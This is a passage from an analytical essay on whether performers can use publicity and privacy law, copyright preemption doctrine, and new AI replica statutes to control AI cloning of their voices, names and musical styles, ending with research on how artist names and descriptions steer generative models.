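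*White v. Samsung* (1992) went further. A Samsung advertisement for video recorders showed a robot in a wig, gown and jewellery beside a game board recognisable from *Wheel of Fortune*, the television show on which Vanna White turned the letters. The Ninth Circuit held that the robot was not her "likeness" under the California statute. But it allowed a common-law claim, reasoning that an advertiser can exploit a celebrity's identity without using her name or face. A jury later awarded White $403,000.

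The US Supreme Court has decided only one right-of-publicity case, *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977). Hugo Zacchini performed an act of about 15 seconds in which he was shot from a cannon into a net. A television reporter filmed it at an Ohio fair after Zacchini had asked him not to, and the station showed the whole act on the news. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the First Amendment, which protects free speech and the press, did not shield the station from Zacchini's claim. Broadcasting the entire act threatened his ability to charge people to see it.

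Zacchini's case protects a performance, but it concerned a film of the actual performance. A model that generates a new guitar solo doesn't show anyone the performance the guitarist gave in 1975. The other three cases all involved advertisements, and a generated song may not advertise anything. A plaintiff would have to argue that the song, or the service that produced it, is a product that exploits her voice commercially.

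### Laws written for AI

Legislators have since passed or proposed laws that deal with replicas directly.

| Law | Who is protected | What counts as imitation | Who may be liable | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act (2024) | Everyone; after death, for ten years and then until two years pass without commercial use | A sound readily identifiable as a person's voice, real or simulated; the act also covers names, photographs and likenesses | Advertisers, people who publish the imitation, and makers of tools whose main purpose is to imitate a particular person | News, comment, parody, some portrayals and fleeting uses, where the First Amendment protects them |
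| California's replica law for the dead (in force 2025) | People whose identity had commercial value when they died | A highly realistic computer-made voice or likeness in a film or recording | Anyone who produces or distributes it | News, comment, parody, biography and fleeting uses |
| New York's replica law for the dead (2021), as first enacted | Performers who lived in New York when they died | A computer-made performance realistic enough to pass for the performer's own | Anyone who uses it in a scripted film or programme, or a live musical performance, in a way likely to deceive the public about permission | Parody, comment, news and biography |
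| Federal NO FAKES Act (not passed) | Everyone, including the dead for a limited time | A highly realistic computer-made voice or visual likeness that people can readily identify | People who publish it, makers of tools dedicated to cloning particular people, and platforms that ignore notices | News, biography, comment, parody and fleeting uses |

For living people, California still relies on its older statute and on cases such as Midler's, and New York relies on a general privacy statute. Both states also regulate replica clauses in performers' contracts.

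The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024), or ELVIS Act, is the broadest of the four. A person who knowingly makes someone's voice or likeness available to the public without permission can be liable even without advertising anything. The definition of "voice" does not mention computers, and Latham & Watkins' *The ELVIS Act* interprets it as covering human soundalikes. Dickinson Wright's *Suspicious Minds* warns that it might even apply to cover bands.

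The US Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* would cover only computer-generated replicas. A toolmaker would be liable only if its product is designed mainly to clone specifically identified people without authorisation, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. The developer of a general-purpose music generator would therefore probably not be liable, even if some users made it sing like a particular star. A user who then put the song online could be liable for the greater of $5,000 or the actual losses and profits, if they knew the replica was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out.

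Platforms would have to remove a replica after receiving a valid notice. Sites that mainly host users' uploads would also have to block later copies of the same file. A platform that made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work.

Two provisions complicate the commentary's division between the work and the person. Under the bill, remixes and samples that the copyright holder has authorised do not count as replicas, so the label's permission would be enough for those. Both the bill and the ELVIS Act also let a record label sue over the imitation of an artist under exclusive contract to it. A label can therefore defend a featured singer's voice without owning it, but it could not sue on that basis for most session players, because it has no exclusive contract with them.

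The bill is the fourth version in about three years, as Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) notes, and it has a companion in the House. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026. It went on the Senate's calendar six days later. *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act* (Galindo, 2026) reports that Lourd, head of the talent agency CAA, was still urging Congress to pass it on 21 November. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. It would leave in place claims over replicas that state law already allowed on 2 January 2025, which should preserve the Tennessee and California laws.

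### Cloned voices in court

*Lehrman v. Lovo* is the fullest American ruling so far on cloned voices. According to the complaint, the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sold recordings through the freelance site Fiverr to buyers who turned out to represent Lovo, an AI voice company. One buyer paid Lehrman $1,200 and promised that the recordings were for academic research only. The other paid Sage $400 and told her that they were test scripts for radio advertisements. The complaint says the two actors later heard a podcast with a narrator who sounded exactly like Lehrman, and discovered that Lovo was selling clones of both their voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

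Oetken dismissed the actors' copyright claim over the clones because copyright law allows people to imitate the sounds on a recording, however closely, if they do not copy the recording itself. He also dismissed their trademark claims but let them proceed under New York's privacy statute. Lovo had argued that because the state passed a special law on replicas of the dead, the privacy statute must exclude replicas of the living. Oetken disagreed, noting that New York's highest court had already said a computer-generated image could count as a person's portrait. He saw no reason to treat a voice differently and held that Lovo could not avoid liability by giving the clones made-up names.

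The ruling matters for less famous performers because neither actor was a celebrity. They only had to plausibly allege that people could recognise them, and they had statements from colleagues who did. Lovo also helped their case by advertising its clones as almost indistinguishable from the originals. Oetken added that Lovo's customers could be liable for using the clones.

A session singer whose voice is one of thousands in a music generator's training data would have a harder case than Lehrman and Sage, who alleged that Lovo had copied each of their voices whole. Oetken distinguished this from borrowing separate features such as tone or pitch. The statute probably doesn't cover a blended voice that nobody can connect with a particular singer.

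The actors may never get a final decision. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Oetken halted the case in May 2026 after Lovo filed to liquidate. The company listed assets of about $245,000, so even a victory might bring them little money.

Other courts have since let similar claims continue. David Greene, a former host on the US public radio network NPR, says Google imitated his voice for NotebookLM, a tool that turns documents into podcast-style conversations. A federal judge sent the case back to a California state court in July 2026 (Vondran, 2026, *AI Voice Misappropriation Lawsuit Against Google Returns to California State Court*). In October the state judge rejected Google's argument that Greene had no legal claim even if his allegations were true (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In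 Court*). Google says it used a paid actor. If so, Greene may have to show that the company set out to imitate him, since *Midler* concerned deliberate imitation. The musicians' suit against Suno also survived a request to dismiss it in November, The Tokyo Ticker reports.

A Tokyo court has gone further and ruled on the merits. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*, reports that the anime actor Kenjiro Tsuda sued the anonymous operator of a TikTok account that had used an AI version of his voice in more than 180 videos. The operator argued that the voice only sounded like Tsuda's. On 30 September the court held that exploiting the commercial appeal of Tsuda's voice infringed his publicity rights, the first time a Japanese court had recognised a right to one's voice. It refused to order the videos deleted because the account had already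 closed.

### Whether a guitar can be a voice

A featured singer has the best protection. If a company cloned her voice to sell a product, she could probably sue in California, New York or Tennessee, subject to the rules on where the use took place. The NO FAKES Act would give her a federal claim as well.

A famous guitarist has the same protection for his name and face, but apparently not for the sound of his playing. The Trichordist lists instrumental technique alongside vocal timbre among the recognisable characteristics an AI system might imitate. Courts have protected vocal timbre, but no leading American decision appears to give a musician a publicity right in the sound of an instrument.

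He could still argue from older cases. In 1974 the Ninth Circuit let the racing driver Lothar Motschenbacher sue over a cigarette commercial that showed his car. His face wasn't visible and the advertiser had changed the car's number, but the car's distinctive decoration could have identified him. Together with the Vanna White case, this suggests that anything the public firmly associates with one person might count as identity in California. If an amplifier company used an AI-generated solo that most listeners took for Carlos Santana's playing, Santana would have a serious claim.

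The argument is weaker outside advertising, and it has to overcome the distinction between voice and style in the Waits case. A singer's voice comes from her body, while a guitarist's sound depends partly on equipment anyone can buy and partly on habits other players learn by copying. New York also gives less protection than California against uses that merely evoke a person's identity. In 2018, its highest court rejected the actress Lindsay Lohan's claim over a video-game character because it saw the character as only a generic young woman on a beach.

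The new statutes give a living guitarist little more. The NO FAKES Act covers a "voice or visual likeness", and although it does not define "voice", few judges would read the word to include the sound of a guitar. The ELVIS Act gives the guitarist a slightly better argument because it defines voice as "a sound in a medium" that listeners can attribute to a particular individual. But the same sentence also mentions the person's actual voice or a simulation of it, which suggests the legislators meant singing and speaking.

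New York's law on deceased performers is the most useful to instrumentalists. Its definition of a performer includes people who played a musical instrument for a living, and it protects against realistic imitations of their performances. A dead guitarist's heirs might therefore object to a computer-generated concert by him, though living guitarists in New York have no equivalent right in their playing.

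In New York and Tennessee, an unknown session violinist could sue if a company used her name or photograph in an advertisement, because neither state requires fame. California does not always require it either. In 2011 a federal judge there let ordinary Facebook users sue over advertisements that showed their endorsements to their friends. But California's rule on voice imitation protects only widely known voices. An imitation of the violinist's playing also does not use her identity if nobody can recognise it as hers, and even her colleagues might not recognise her in a section of twelve.

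The NO FAKES Act would expressly excuse a resemblance to someone who lacks public recognition if it was "purely coincidental", but someone who deliberately cloned an unknown singer could still be liable. The singer might have trouble proving that the resemblance was deliberate because, unlike the developer, she doesn't know what went into the model.

These laws therefore fit the AFM's instrumentalists poorly. The commentary's identity argument would give them control over their names and faces but little over the sound they make for a living.

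### The free-speech limits

A newspaper may print a musician's name without paying him, and a comedian may mock his singing. New York's privacy statute does not cover newsworthy uses, and the newer laws list similar exemptions. Tennessee's law exempts the uses it lists only to the extent that the First Amendment already protects them. Someone who makes a satirical song may not know whether it is exempt until a judge decides.

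California courts apply a transformative-use test to works that depict real people, asking whether the artist has added enough to turn the likeness into something new or whether the imitation is the main point of the work. The state's supreme court adopted the test in 2001, when it ruled against an artist who sold T-shirts with a realistic drawing of the Three Stooges. In 2003, the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter lost to a comic-book publisher that had turned the brothers into half-worm villains. In 2011, a court sided with the band No Doubt against the makers of the video game *Band Hero*, because the game showed realistic versions of its members playing songs, which is what they were famous for.

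A cloned singer performing a new love song looks much more like No Doubt's case than the Winters', because people would mainly listen for the voice, even if the melody and words were original. A generated track that mixes many influences and identifies nobody would hardly need the defence.

Judge Kozinski, who later wanted to give Cindy Garcia a copyright in her film performance, made the best-known case against broad identity rights in 1993, when he dissented from his court's refusal to reconsider Vanna White's victory. He objected that the ruling let celebrities stop others from merely reminding the public of them. He argued that artists and advertisers all borrow from earlier work, and that such a broad right would make parody risky. His criticism is persuasive against a right to control anything that evokes a person, but much less so against a ban on realistic clones, because a comedian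 can usually mock a singer without making listeners believe they are hearing her.

Critics of the NO FAKES Act worry more about how platforms would behave. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship and miss the real privacy harms of replicas. Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* reports that the American Civil Liberties Union opposes the bill, as does the technology trade group NetChoice, which said that platforms would have a financial incentive to remove lawful material.

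The bill's procedure gives them some reason for concern. A person who wants a removed video restored must send a statement under penalty of perjury, with a signature witnessed by a notary. Even then the platform may refuse, and if it does restore the video, it must first wait at least 14 days. A parody of a politician could easily stay offline until after an election. Supporters can point out that anyone who sends a false notice would owe at least $25,000, and that a notice sent without considering the exemptions in good faith would count as false. This should deter careless complaints, though the victim of a false notice would have to sue to collect.

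The sponsors' examples show why they want a broad law. The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* cites a viral song with fake vocals by Drake and The Weeknd, and a recording that made a Baltimore school principal appear to insult staff and students. The song is a standard right-of-publicity problem. But the principal's voice had no commercial value, and defamation law already covers false recordings that damage someone's reputation. A new right would help him mainly by getting the recording taken down faster.

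Musicians also have their own reason to be wary of a broad right, because producers often hire session players to sound like someone else. A law that protected a guitarist's sound against every imitator could take work from other guitarists. Ula Hedwig had sung with Midler for years, so some resemblance was part of what she had to offer. The NO FAKES Act would avoid this problem, since it would still let a producer hire a human guitarist to play like a famous one.

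## When copyright law overrides a performer's identity claim

A singer with an otherwise good publicity claim under state law can still lose because federal copyright law displaces the claim. This rule, called preemption, is the strongest legal objection to the commentary's argument. The Trichordist treats copyright and identity as separate bodies of law, so a licence under one does not affect rights under the other. But where they overlap, federal law prevails under the Constitution, and only the label may have the right to object to the use of a recording.

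### The two-part test

Section 301 of the federal Copyright Act, *Preemption with respect to other laws*, took effect in 1978. Under it, a state-law claim fails if it meets two conditions. The first is that the claim concerns a type of work that copyright covers, such as a song, film or sound recording. The second is that it asserts a right "equivalent" to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy or adapt the work.

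A state could not create its own right for poets to stop people from copying their poems, because that right would be equivalent to copyright. It could still punish a publisher for selling a poem under a false author's name, because the offense would be lying about who wrote it.

The House committee that reported on the bill expected publicity claims to survive if they had elements "different in kind from copyright infringement", such as an invasion of personal rights. It left judges to decide how different a claim must be. Publicity law usually requires proof that the defendant exploited someone's identity, which copyright law does not, so if any extra element were enough, copyright law would never override a publicity claim. Many judges therefore look for a difference that changes the nature of the claim.

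Section 301 does not limit rights under other federal statutes, so it would not block a false endorsement claim, the AFM's suit under federal labour law, or the NO FAKES Act if Congress passes it. Since October 2018, Section 301 has also applied to new uses of recordings made before February 1972, so a musician who played on a 1965 session cannot avoid it by citing the recording's age.

### Debra Laws and the ten-second sample

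In 1979 the singer Debra Laws signed a recording agreement with Elektra/Asylum Records. It gave Elektra the copyright in her master recordings, the right to license them and permission to use her name in connection with them. Elektra promised not to license the masters for some purposes, including advertising, without her written consent. Laws recorded "Very Special" two years later.

According to Judge Jay Bybee's opinion in *Laws v. Sony Music Entertainment Inc* (2006), Elektra's agent licensed a sample of the recording to Sony in November 2002 for "All I Have", by Jennifer Lopez and LL Cool J. The new song opened with about ten seconds of the sample and repeated shorter pieces in the background. Sony credited Laws in the CD booklet, as the licence required, but nobody asked her permission or paid her. The song reached number one, and together with Lopez's album it made more than $40 million.

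Laws sued Sony in California for misappropriating her voice and name. She argued that copyright protects a work of art, whereas her claim protected her persona. This is almost exactly the commentary's first premise, but the Ninth Circuit found that it did not help her, because her whole complaint was about Sony's use of the copyrighted recording itself. In Bette Midler's case, by contrast, Ford's agency had hired someone to imitate her.

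On the second part of the test, Laws pointed out that California's publicity statute requires a commercial purpose and copyright law does not. The court replied that she was still objecting to the reproduction of a sample. Bybee also feared that if she won, "virtually every use of a copyrighted sound recording" would infringe the performer's right of publicity. A company could then never rely on a licence from the label alone.

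The court held that Laws had no state-law claim against Sony for using her voice in this way, but it did not hold that Elektra owned her voice. If Elektra had broken its promises, she could sue it for breach of contract, and her lawyer said she had already done so. The opinion is weakest on her name, which copyright does not protect and which the judges hardly discussed.

The Ninth Circuit later applied the same rule to a woman who had voiced a baby murloc, a creature in the video game *World of Warcraft*, at the request of the game's maker, Blizzard. Her claim that Blizzard had misappropriated her voice also failed.

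### 50 Cent and the unlicensed mixtape

Sony had a licence, but a defendant may not need one to benefit from preemption. In 2015 the rapper Rick Ross gave away a mixtape of 26 remixes. One of them contained about thirty seconds of 50 Cent performing "In Da Club", and the track list credited 50 Cent by name. Ross had not asked him or the label that owned the recording for permission. 50 Cent, whose real name is Curtis Jackson, sued Ross under Connecticut's right of publicity.

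Judge Pierre Leval's opinion in *Jackson v. Roberts* (2020) relies mainly on implied preemption, under which a state law is invalid if it obstructs the purposes of federal law, even where section 301 does not apply. Leval weighed Connecticut's interest in the claim against the claim's interference with copyright. He accepted that states have substantial interests in preventing false endorsements and in protecting privacy and reputation. They may also stop people from selling goods whose value lies mainly in someone else's persona.

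Leval found almost none of this in 50 Cent's case. Rappers commonly sampled one another on mixtapes without permission, and 50 Cent had done it too. Ross had credited 18 artists, including Adele and Kendrick Lamar, and no reasonable listener would have thought they all endorsed him. He concluded that the suit was a "thinly disguised effort" to control a recording that 50 Cent did not own.

Leval held in the alternative that section 301 barred the claim over the voice. He relied on implied preemption alone for the stage name, reasoning that people who distribute a recording must be able to say truthfully who performs on it. Tushnet (2020), in *Second Circuit finds conflict preemption of publicity rts for unauthorized music sample*, agreed with the ruling on implied preemption. Leval had drawn on her earlier argument that publicity claims should survive when they protect consumers, reputation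 or privacy.

Ross had presumably infringed the label's copyright, but Leval wrote that the owner's exclusive rights must include the choice to tolerate an infringement. This is a problem for anyone who shares Nolan's worry about passive studios, because if a studio ignores an AI developer's copying, its actors probably cannot use publicity law to challenge it. A developer that trained without a licence could also argue that copyright law preempts performers' claims while the labels were suing it for infringement.

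### The blues musicians and the football narrator

Performers have done better when the defendant used their identities commercially. Roy Ames, a producer of Texas blues, licensed old recordings to the reissue label Collectibles and also purported to license the performers' names and photographs. Judge Edith Jones's opinion in *Brown v. Ames* (2000) upheld an award of $127,000 to the musicians, songwriters, producers and heirs who sued over the use of their names and likenesses. That was about five times what the same defendants owed for copyright infringement.

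The Fifth Circuit reasoned that a name does not become copyrightable because someone prints it on a CD. The ruling is less useful against Universal or Warner than it was against Ames, who had no right to market the recordings. Jones noted that publicity law ordinarily lets an authorised publisher identify a performer truthfully, and that the court might have ruled differently if Texas allowed suits against such publishers.

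A company that owns the recording can also lose. John Facenda, a Philadelphia broadcaster, narrated American football films for NFL Films. Shortly before he died, he signed a release that let the company use recordings of his voice, provided the use did not endorse a product. In 2005 the company used three clips of his voice in *The Making of Madden NFL 06*, a 22-minute television programme promoting a video game. His estate sued, and in *Facenda v. NFL Films* (2008) the Third Circuit upheld its claim under Pennsylvania's publicity statute.

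The judges held that Facenda's voice was outside the subject matter of copyright, even on a recording, because it was inseparable from his identity. They then considered implied preemption, using a framework from the copyright scholar David Nimmer. Under this framework, a court first decides whether the defendant used the recording for advertising or in an expressive work, then looks at what the performer originally agreed to make. Facenda had agreed to narrate films about games and had expressly refused to endorse products.

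*Facenda* is the best authority for the commentary's second premise, since the NFL owned the recordings and still needed permission to use them as it did. But the judges made performers who sign away copyright responsible for reserving their publicity rights. They also agreed with the result in Laws's case and warned against extending the right from commercial advertisements to artistic works, because entertainment companies would then need a second licence from the artist in every case.

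### Using the work or using the person

The courts' outcomes are more consistent than their reasoning. If a recorded voice is always outside copyright, as the Third Circuit held, Debra Laws's claim should also have survived section 301. Licensing does not explain the outcomes either, because Sony won with a licence and Ross won without one. The use of an actual recording does not explain them, because the NFL used one and lost.

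Leval offered the most useful explanation by asking whether the defendant sought an advantage from the work itself or from the plaintiff's identity. He called the second "identity emphasis". Sony used a piece of music to make more music, while the NFL used a voice that viewers associated with football to promote a game.

Cases about photographs mostly follow the same pattern. The clothing company Abercrombie & Fitch bought a picture of surfers, printed their names in its catalogue and sold shirts like the ones they were wearing. Copyright law did not preempt the surfers' publicity claim. Two former college athletes lost when they sued a website that sold photographs of their games with the copyright owner's permission. The law firm Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Rules on Copyright Preemption of Right of Publicity Claims* concludes from the athletes' case that how a company uses a likeness determines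 whether copyright law preempts the claim.

Leval's test is harder to apply to music than to shirts. A producer may choose a sample because listeners will recognise the singer, so that both the work and the singer's identity are part of the sample's appeal.

### Why copyright permits imitation

Laws lost because Sony had copied her recording. A company that only imitates a recording is in a different position, because copyright law deliberately allows imitation. Section 114(b), as published on Justia, gives the owner of a sound recording control over copies and remixes of the actual sounds, but not over a recording that "consists entirely of an independent fixation of other sounds", even if those sounds imitate the original. The House report in the U.S. Code's *Scope of exclusive rights in sound recordings* confirms that this holds even when a performer simulates another's performance "as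 exactly as possible". A tribute band with a licence for the songs can therefore record them in the original group's style without the label's permission.

Midler won against Ford even though her imitator did what section 114(b) allows. The usual explanation is that the section limits the rights of the recording's owner and does not deal with a singer's rights in her own voice. Midler did not seek damages for the use of the song, and the Ninth Circuit called her voice "more personal than any work of authorship".

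That answer is persuasive for advertisements but weaker for music. According to the House report reproduced in the U.S. Code, federal copyright law fully preempts a state right even where the federal right is narrower. A state therefore cannot simply restore a protection against copying that Congress left out. In 2008 a federal court in Michigan ruled against the rock band the Romantics, who had sued over a *Guitar Hero* game that included a re-recorded version of one of their songs. The band claimed that the new version appropriated their distinctive sound, but the judge held that copyright law preempted the claim.

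Nancy Sinatra had lost a similar argument in 1970. Goodyear had licensed "These Boots Are Made for Walkin'" for tyre advertisements and used unknown singers to perform it. The Ninth Circuit thought Sinatra was really claiming rights to the song, which belonged to someone else, and wondered whether anyone would have recognised her voice in a different song.

### Four uses by an AI company

The appeals courts decided these cases before the present disputes over music generators, so applying the decisions to AI involves some prediction. Preemption is most likely when a developer copies recordings to train a model. A singer who sued over this would be objecting to reproduction, which is one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. Nobody hears her during training, so the developer is not yet using her identity to attract anyone.

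Her position would be worse still if a court found the training to be fair use, because Leval gave interference with fair use as one reason for preemption. She might reply that the developer copied the recordings to extract her voice and sell it. That would be a better claim, but it would depend on the later sale of the voice.

If an output contains a recognisable fragment of her record, the facts are close to those of *Laws*, and preemption is again likely. If the developer had a licence, she would have to rely on her contract with the label. Without one, the label could sue for infringement, but under *Jackson* she probably could not. She would have a stronger claim if someone used the fragment to advertise an unrelated product, as the NFL did with Facenda's voice.

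AI complicates this second use because a model computes new sound instead of splicing in a piece of the original. A developer might therefore argue that section 114(b) permits even a near-exact passage as an independent recording. A court could reject this argument because the section also covers copies that "indirectly recapture the actual sounds". Winning the argument would weaken the developer's preemption defence, because it would establish that the disputed performance was not in the copyrighted recording.

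A performer's claim over a new performance in a cloned voice should usually survive section 301. Bybee limited his holding to cases where a copyrighted recording contains the entire disputed performance, and no such recording exists of a song the singer never sang. A good clone also removes the doubt in Sinatra's case, because listeners can recognise the voice in any song.

The Southern District of New York (2025) took an approach consistent with this in the case of the voice actors whose voices Lovo cloned. It wrote that New York's privacy statute, unlike copyright law, was "tailored to balance the unique interests at stake", and so treated the gap in copyright as a reason to turn to state law. Tushnet (2025), in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, found the opinion useful but did not endorse every detail. The ruling is an early one by a single trial judge and concerned a voice-over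 service, so a court might still treat songs differently.

Implied preemption is the greater threat to performers' claims over cloned songs. A developer could argue that Congress deliberately allowed imitation and that a state ban obstructs that choice. A claim over a fake duet by two stars might still survive, because the duet's value would lie mainly in their personas. The claim is weaker for an obscure backing singer whose voice a developer cloned only because it sounded pleasant. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which may reach human soundalikes, is more vulnerable to preemption than laws limited to digital replicas because it comes closer to forbidding what section 114(b) allows.

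Preemption is least likely when a company sells a feature under a musician's name. If a music service charged extra for solos labelled with the name of the guitarist from the 1975 session, it would be using his name to attract customers, and a name is not a work of authorship. Kyland Young, a contestant on the television show *Big Brother*, brought a related claim over Reface, an app that uses AI to swap faces. He said the app used his likeness to sell subscriptions. In 2023 a federal judge in California rejected a preemption defence and let the claim proceed because it was about more than the distribution of copyrighted clips.

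*Jackson* shows that an accurate credit is treated differently. Udio's planned Starstruck service could involve both kinds of naming. In its Remix mode, an artist's name might only identify the recording users were altering, and a claim over that use would probably fail. The artist would have a much better case if the Create mode attached the same name to a newly generated song.

The commentary's claim that a licence of a master recording is not a licence of the person therefore helps the performer least when the developer uses only the recording. The claim is still true in that case, but state law probably gives her no separate right to withhold permission. The claim is strongest when a system uses her name or voice to make something new.

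The session guitarist gains less from this than the singer does. Developers mainly use his recordings for training, and state law may not protect the sound of his playing even when copyright law allows it to. He has to rely on his contract, and according to the House report on section 301, people remain free to sue for breach of contract. The actors in the Lovo case also brought contract claims. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors Advance Some Claims in AI Clone, Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that those claims went ahead because Fiverr messages supported the actors' account that Lovo had used the recordings beyond what they agreed to.

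## Creators' names as prompts and the imitation of style

A performer's claim is most likely to avoid preemption when a company uses the performer's name to sell something new, so it matters what a generator does with a name. The Trichordist argues that a name "can become an operational instruction to a generative AI system". This is true of some systems but hardly of others, and even where it is, a user can often get a similar result without typing the name.

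### How a name steers a model

Developers train most generators on works paired with text. The text for a picture is often a caption from a web page, while a recording may come with tags, lyrics or credits. Software converts the words into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that the generator can use. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) describes a common method for music, in which training gives a recording and its description similar embeddings. MuLan, the system that processes prompts for Google's MusicLM, was trained this way on 44 million recordings.

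If the same name appears in the descriptions of many similar recordings, the numbers representing the name end up close to those representing the recordings. The generator learns to produce music that fits the numbers it receives. When a user types the name, the software converts it to numbers, which push the generator towards the sounds that accompanied the name in training.

The effect therefore depends on how many labelled examples the model has seen. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) estimated that image models begin to imitate a person's face or an artist's style after a few hundred training images. To count an artist's images, the researchers found pictures whose captions mentioned the artist's name and discarded those made by someone else. A developer may not remove such pictures from its training data, in which case the model also learns to associate the name with the look of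 tributes and copies.

### What a name changes

An early test shows that the association between artists' names and their styles comes from training. *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists* (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 for artwork by each of 70 artists. A classifier matched the images to the right artist about 81 per cent of the time. With 70 randomly generated names, it got only six right, or 8.6 per cent. The classifier belonged to the same family of software that interprets Stable Diffusion's prompts, so a human viewer might have seen less resemblance.

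Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025) used a much larger dataset of 1.95 million images and 110 artists in *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*. They generated pictures from the same prompt and random starting point, with and without an artist's name, and measured how similar the results were. A lower score meant that the name had changed the picture more. With the model SDXL, the average similarity was 0.57 for short prompts such as "a picture of the ocean in the style of" an artist, and 0.74 for long prompts that also specified other qualities. A second or third name changed the picture less than the first.

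In two newer models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, creators' names often had barely any effect. Su and colleagues suspect that the developers had filtered the training data, and add that describing the style may still work. Developers therefore partly decide whether a name works as a prompt.

Users clearly value artists' names in prompts when the names work. In a random sample of 10,000 Midjourney prompts, about a quarter named at least one artist. *Stylebreeder* (2024) counted 521,464 mentions of the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski in prompts on one image site, Artbreeder.

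Artists can be much less impressed by the imitations. In *The Art That Poses Back* (2026), contemporary artists rated pastiches that ChatGPT had made after three of their works. The average mark for recognisable style was 3.58 out of 10, though the marks varied widely. *Back to Back with a Copy*, a follow-up by Dinu, Mihail and colleagues (2026), used five computer-vision models to compare texture, colour, composition and other features in pastiches of twelve artists. A newer generator came closer to the originals in subject matter and produced more varied pictures. However, a customer who wants a cheap book cover may accept a much weaker imitation than the artist would.

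### Imitation without the name

A user can ask for a style briefly by naming an artist, or can list the style's features instead. Nagarajan and Dong (2025), in *The Name-Free Gap*, tested both with MusicGen, a music generator from Meta, for the singer Billie Eilish and the pianist Ludovico Einaudi. For each artist they made ten clips from a plain prompt, ten with the name added, and fifty with short descriptions that GPT-5 wrote. One description for Eilish was "breathy lead timbre, sub-bass pulses, dry room reverb".

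They then measured how close the clips were to fifteen excerpts from the artist's real recordings. Names generally had the strongest effect, but the descriptions had much of the same effect. By one measure for Eilish, the descriptions did best and the name did slightly worse than the plain prompt. Descriptions of one artist worked less well for the other, so their effect was at least partly specific to the artist and not just a general improvement in the music. The experiment covered only two artists and a small model, and nobody listened to the clips to judge the resemblance.

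For *The Artist is Present*, Coelho (2025) copied the descriptive tags for Bon Iver's album *22, A Million* from the website RateYourMusic, entered them into Udio without the artist's name, and listened to the results. Most did not sound like Bon Iver's singer, Justin Vernon, but several had a falsetto that Coelho found unmistakably similar to his. Coelho sometimes needed ten or fifteen attempts with one prompt to get a clear resemblance. The evidence is only suggestive, because he was the only judge and knew whose voice he was listening for.

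Lyrics may also point a music model to a particular artist. In *Ghost in the Encoder*, Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues (2026) gave an open music model, ACE-Step 1.5, the words of 2,000 songs by 100 artists, with any mention of the artists' names disguised. A simple classifier identified the right artist from the model's internal numbers 34 per cent of the time, against 1 per cent by chance. A method based only on which words the lyrics used was right 8.5 per cent of the time, so the model had added information beyond word choice.

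Much less of this appeared in the music. A classifier given only the generated songs was right 11 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the original recordings. The prompts were the lyrics of existing songs, so new lyrics might not trigger the same association. Still, a filter that checks only for artists' names would miss lyrics used in this way.

Removing a style from a finished model has not worked much better. *Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025) tested eleven methods of erasing the styles of Van Gogh, Monet, Hokusai and Rutkowski from Stable Diffusion 1.4. On a scale of 0 to 1, the methods scored between 0.93 and 0.98 when the prompt named the artist. When the prompt only hinted at the style, for example by describing an oak against a swirling starry night, the scores fell to between 0.18 and 0.58. The method that scored best on these prompts, at 0.58, also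 ruined the model's ability to make other pictures, and the next best scored 0.42.

These were small tests on a 2022 model, but the problem remains. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) still treats descriptions of brushstrokes and textures as a way around name filters. It proposes suppressing a style during generation, and only when a prompt asks for it, because permanently erasing the style can damage the rest of the model.

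### What the services do with names

Suno states in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly* that it left artists' names out of its training metadata, has never allowed prompts for specific artists, and redirects requests that contain a name. If this is true, an artist's name in a prompt should have little direct effect on its models.

*Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (2025), which examined songs published on Suno and Udio between May and October 2024, found that Suno barred artists' names from its style tags. Some users tried to get around the rule by putting the names in the lyrics, in bracketed notes such as "verse 2: kanye west". The data do not show whether this worked.

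*Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suno has since released version 6 in September and plans to retire all earlier versions. Individual artists can choose to take part in future Suno products for payment, according to ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Warner, BMG, and Believe Partnerships* (2026). Licensing the catalogue gives Suno permission to train on those recordings, but a description could still steer the new model towards a singer whose recordings are in the catalogue.

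In 2024, when a user named an artist in a prompt, Udio's software replaced the name with a description. "Adele" became "female vocalist, pop soul, adult contemporary" and several more terms. *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* found 1,000 such replacements, covering 703 artists, among 20,519 Udio songs. Coelho found that Udio accepted and displayed Philip Glass's name in May 2024 but replaced it with other terms by February 2025.

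Replacing an artist's name with a description protects the artist less than it appears to. The name never reaches the music model, but Udio's software still uses it to choose the description that does. Udio does not appear to have published a newer general rule. By contrast, its planned Starstruck service would invite users to choose an artist by name.

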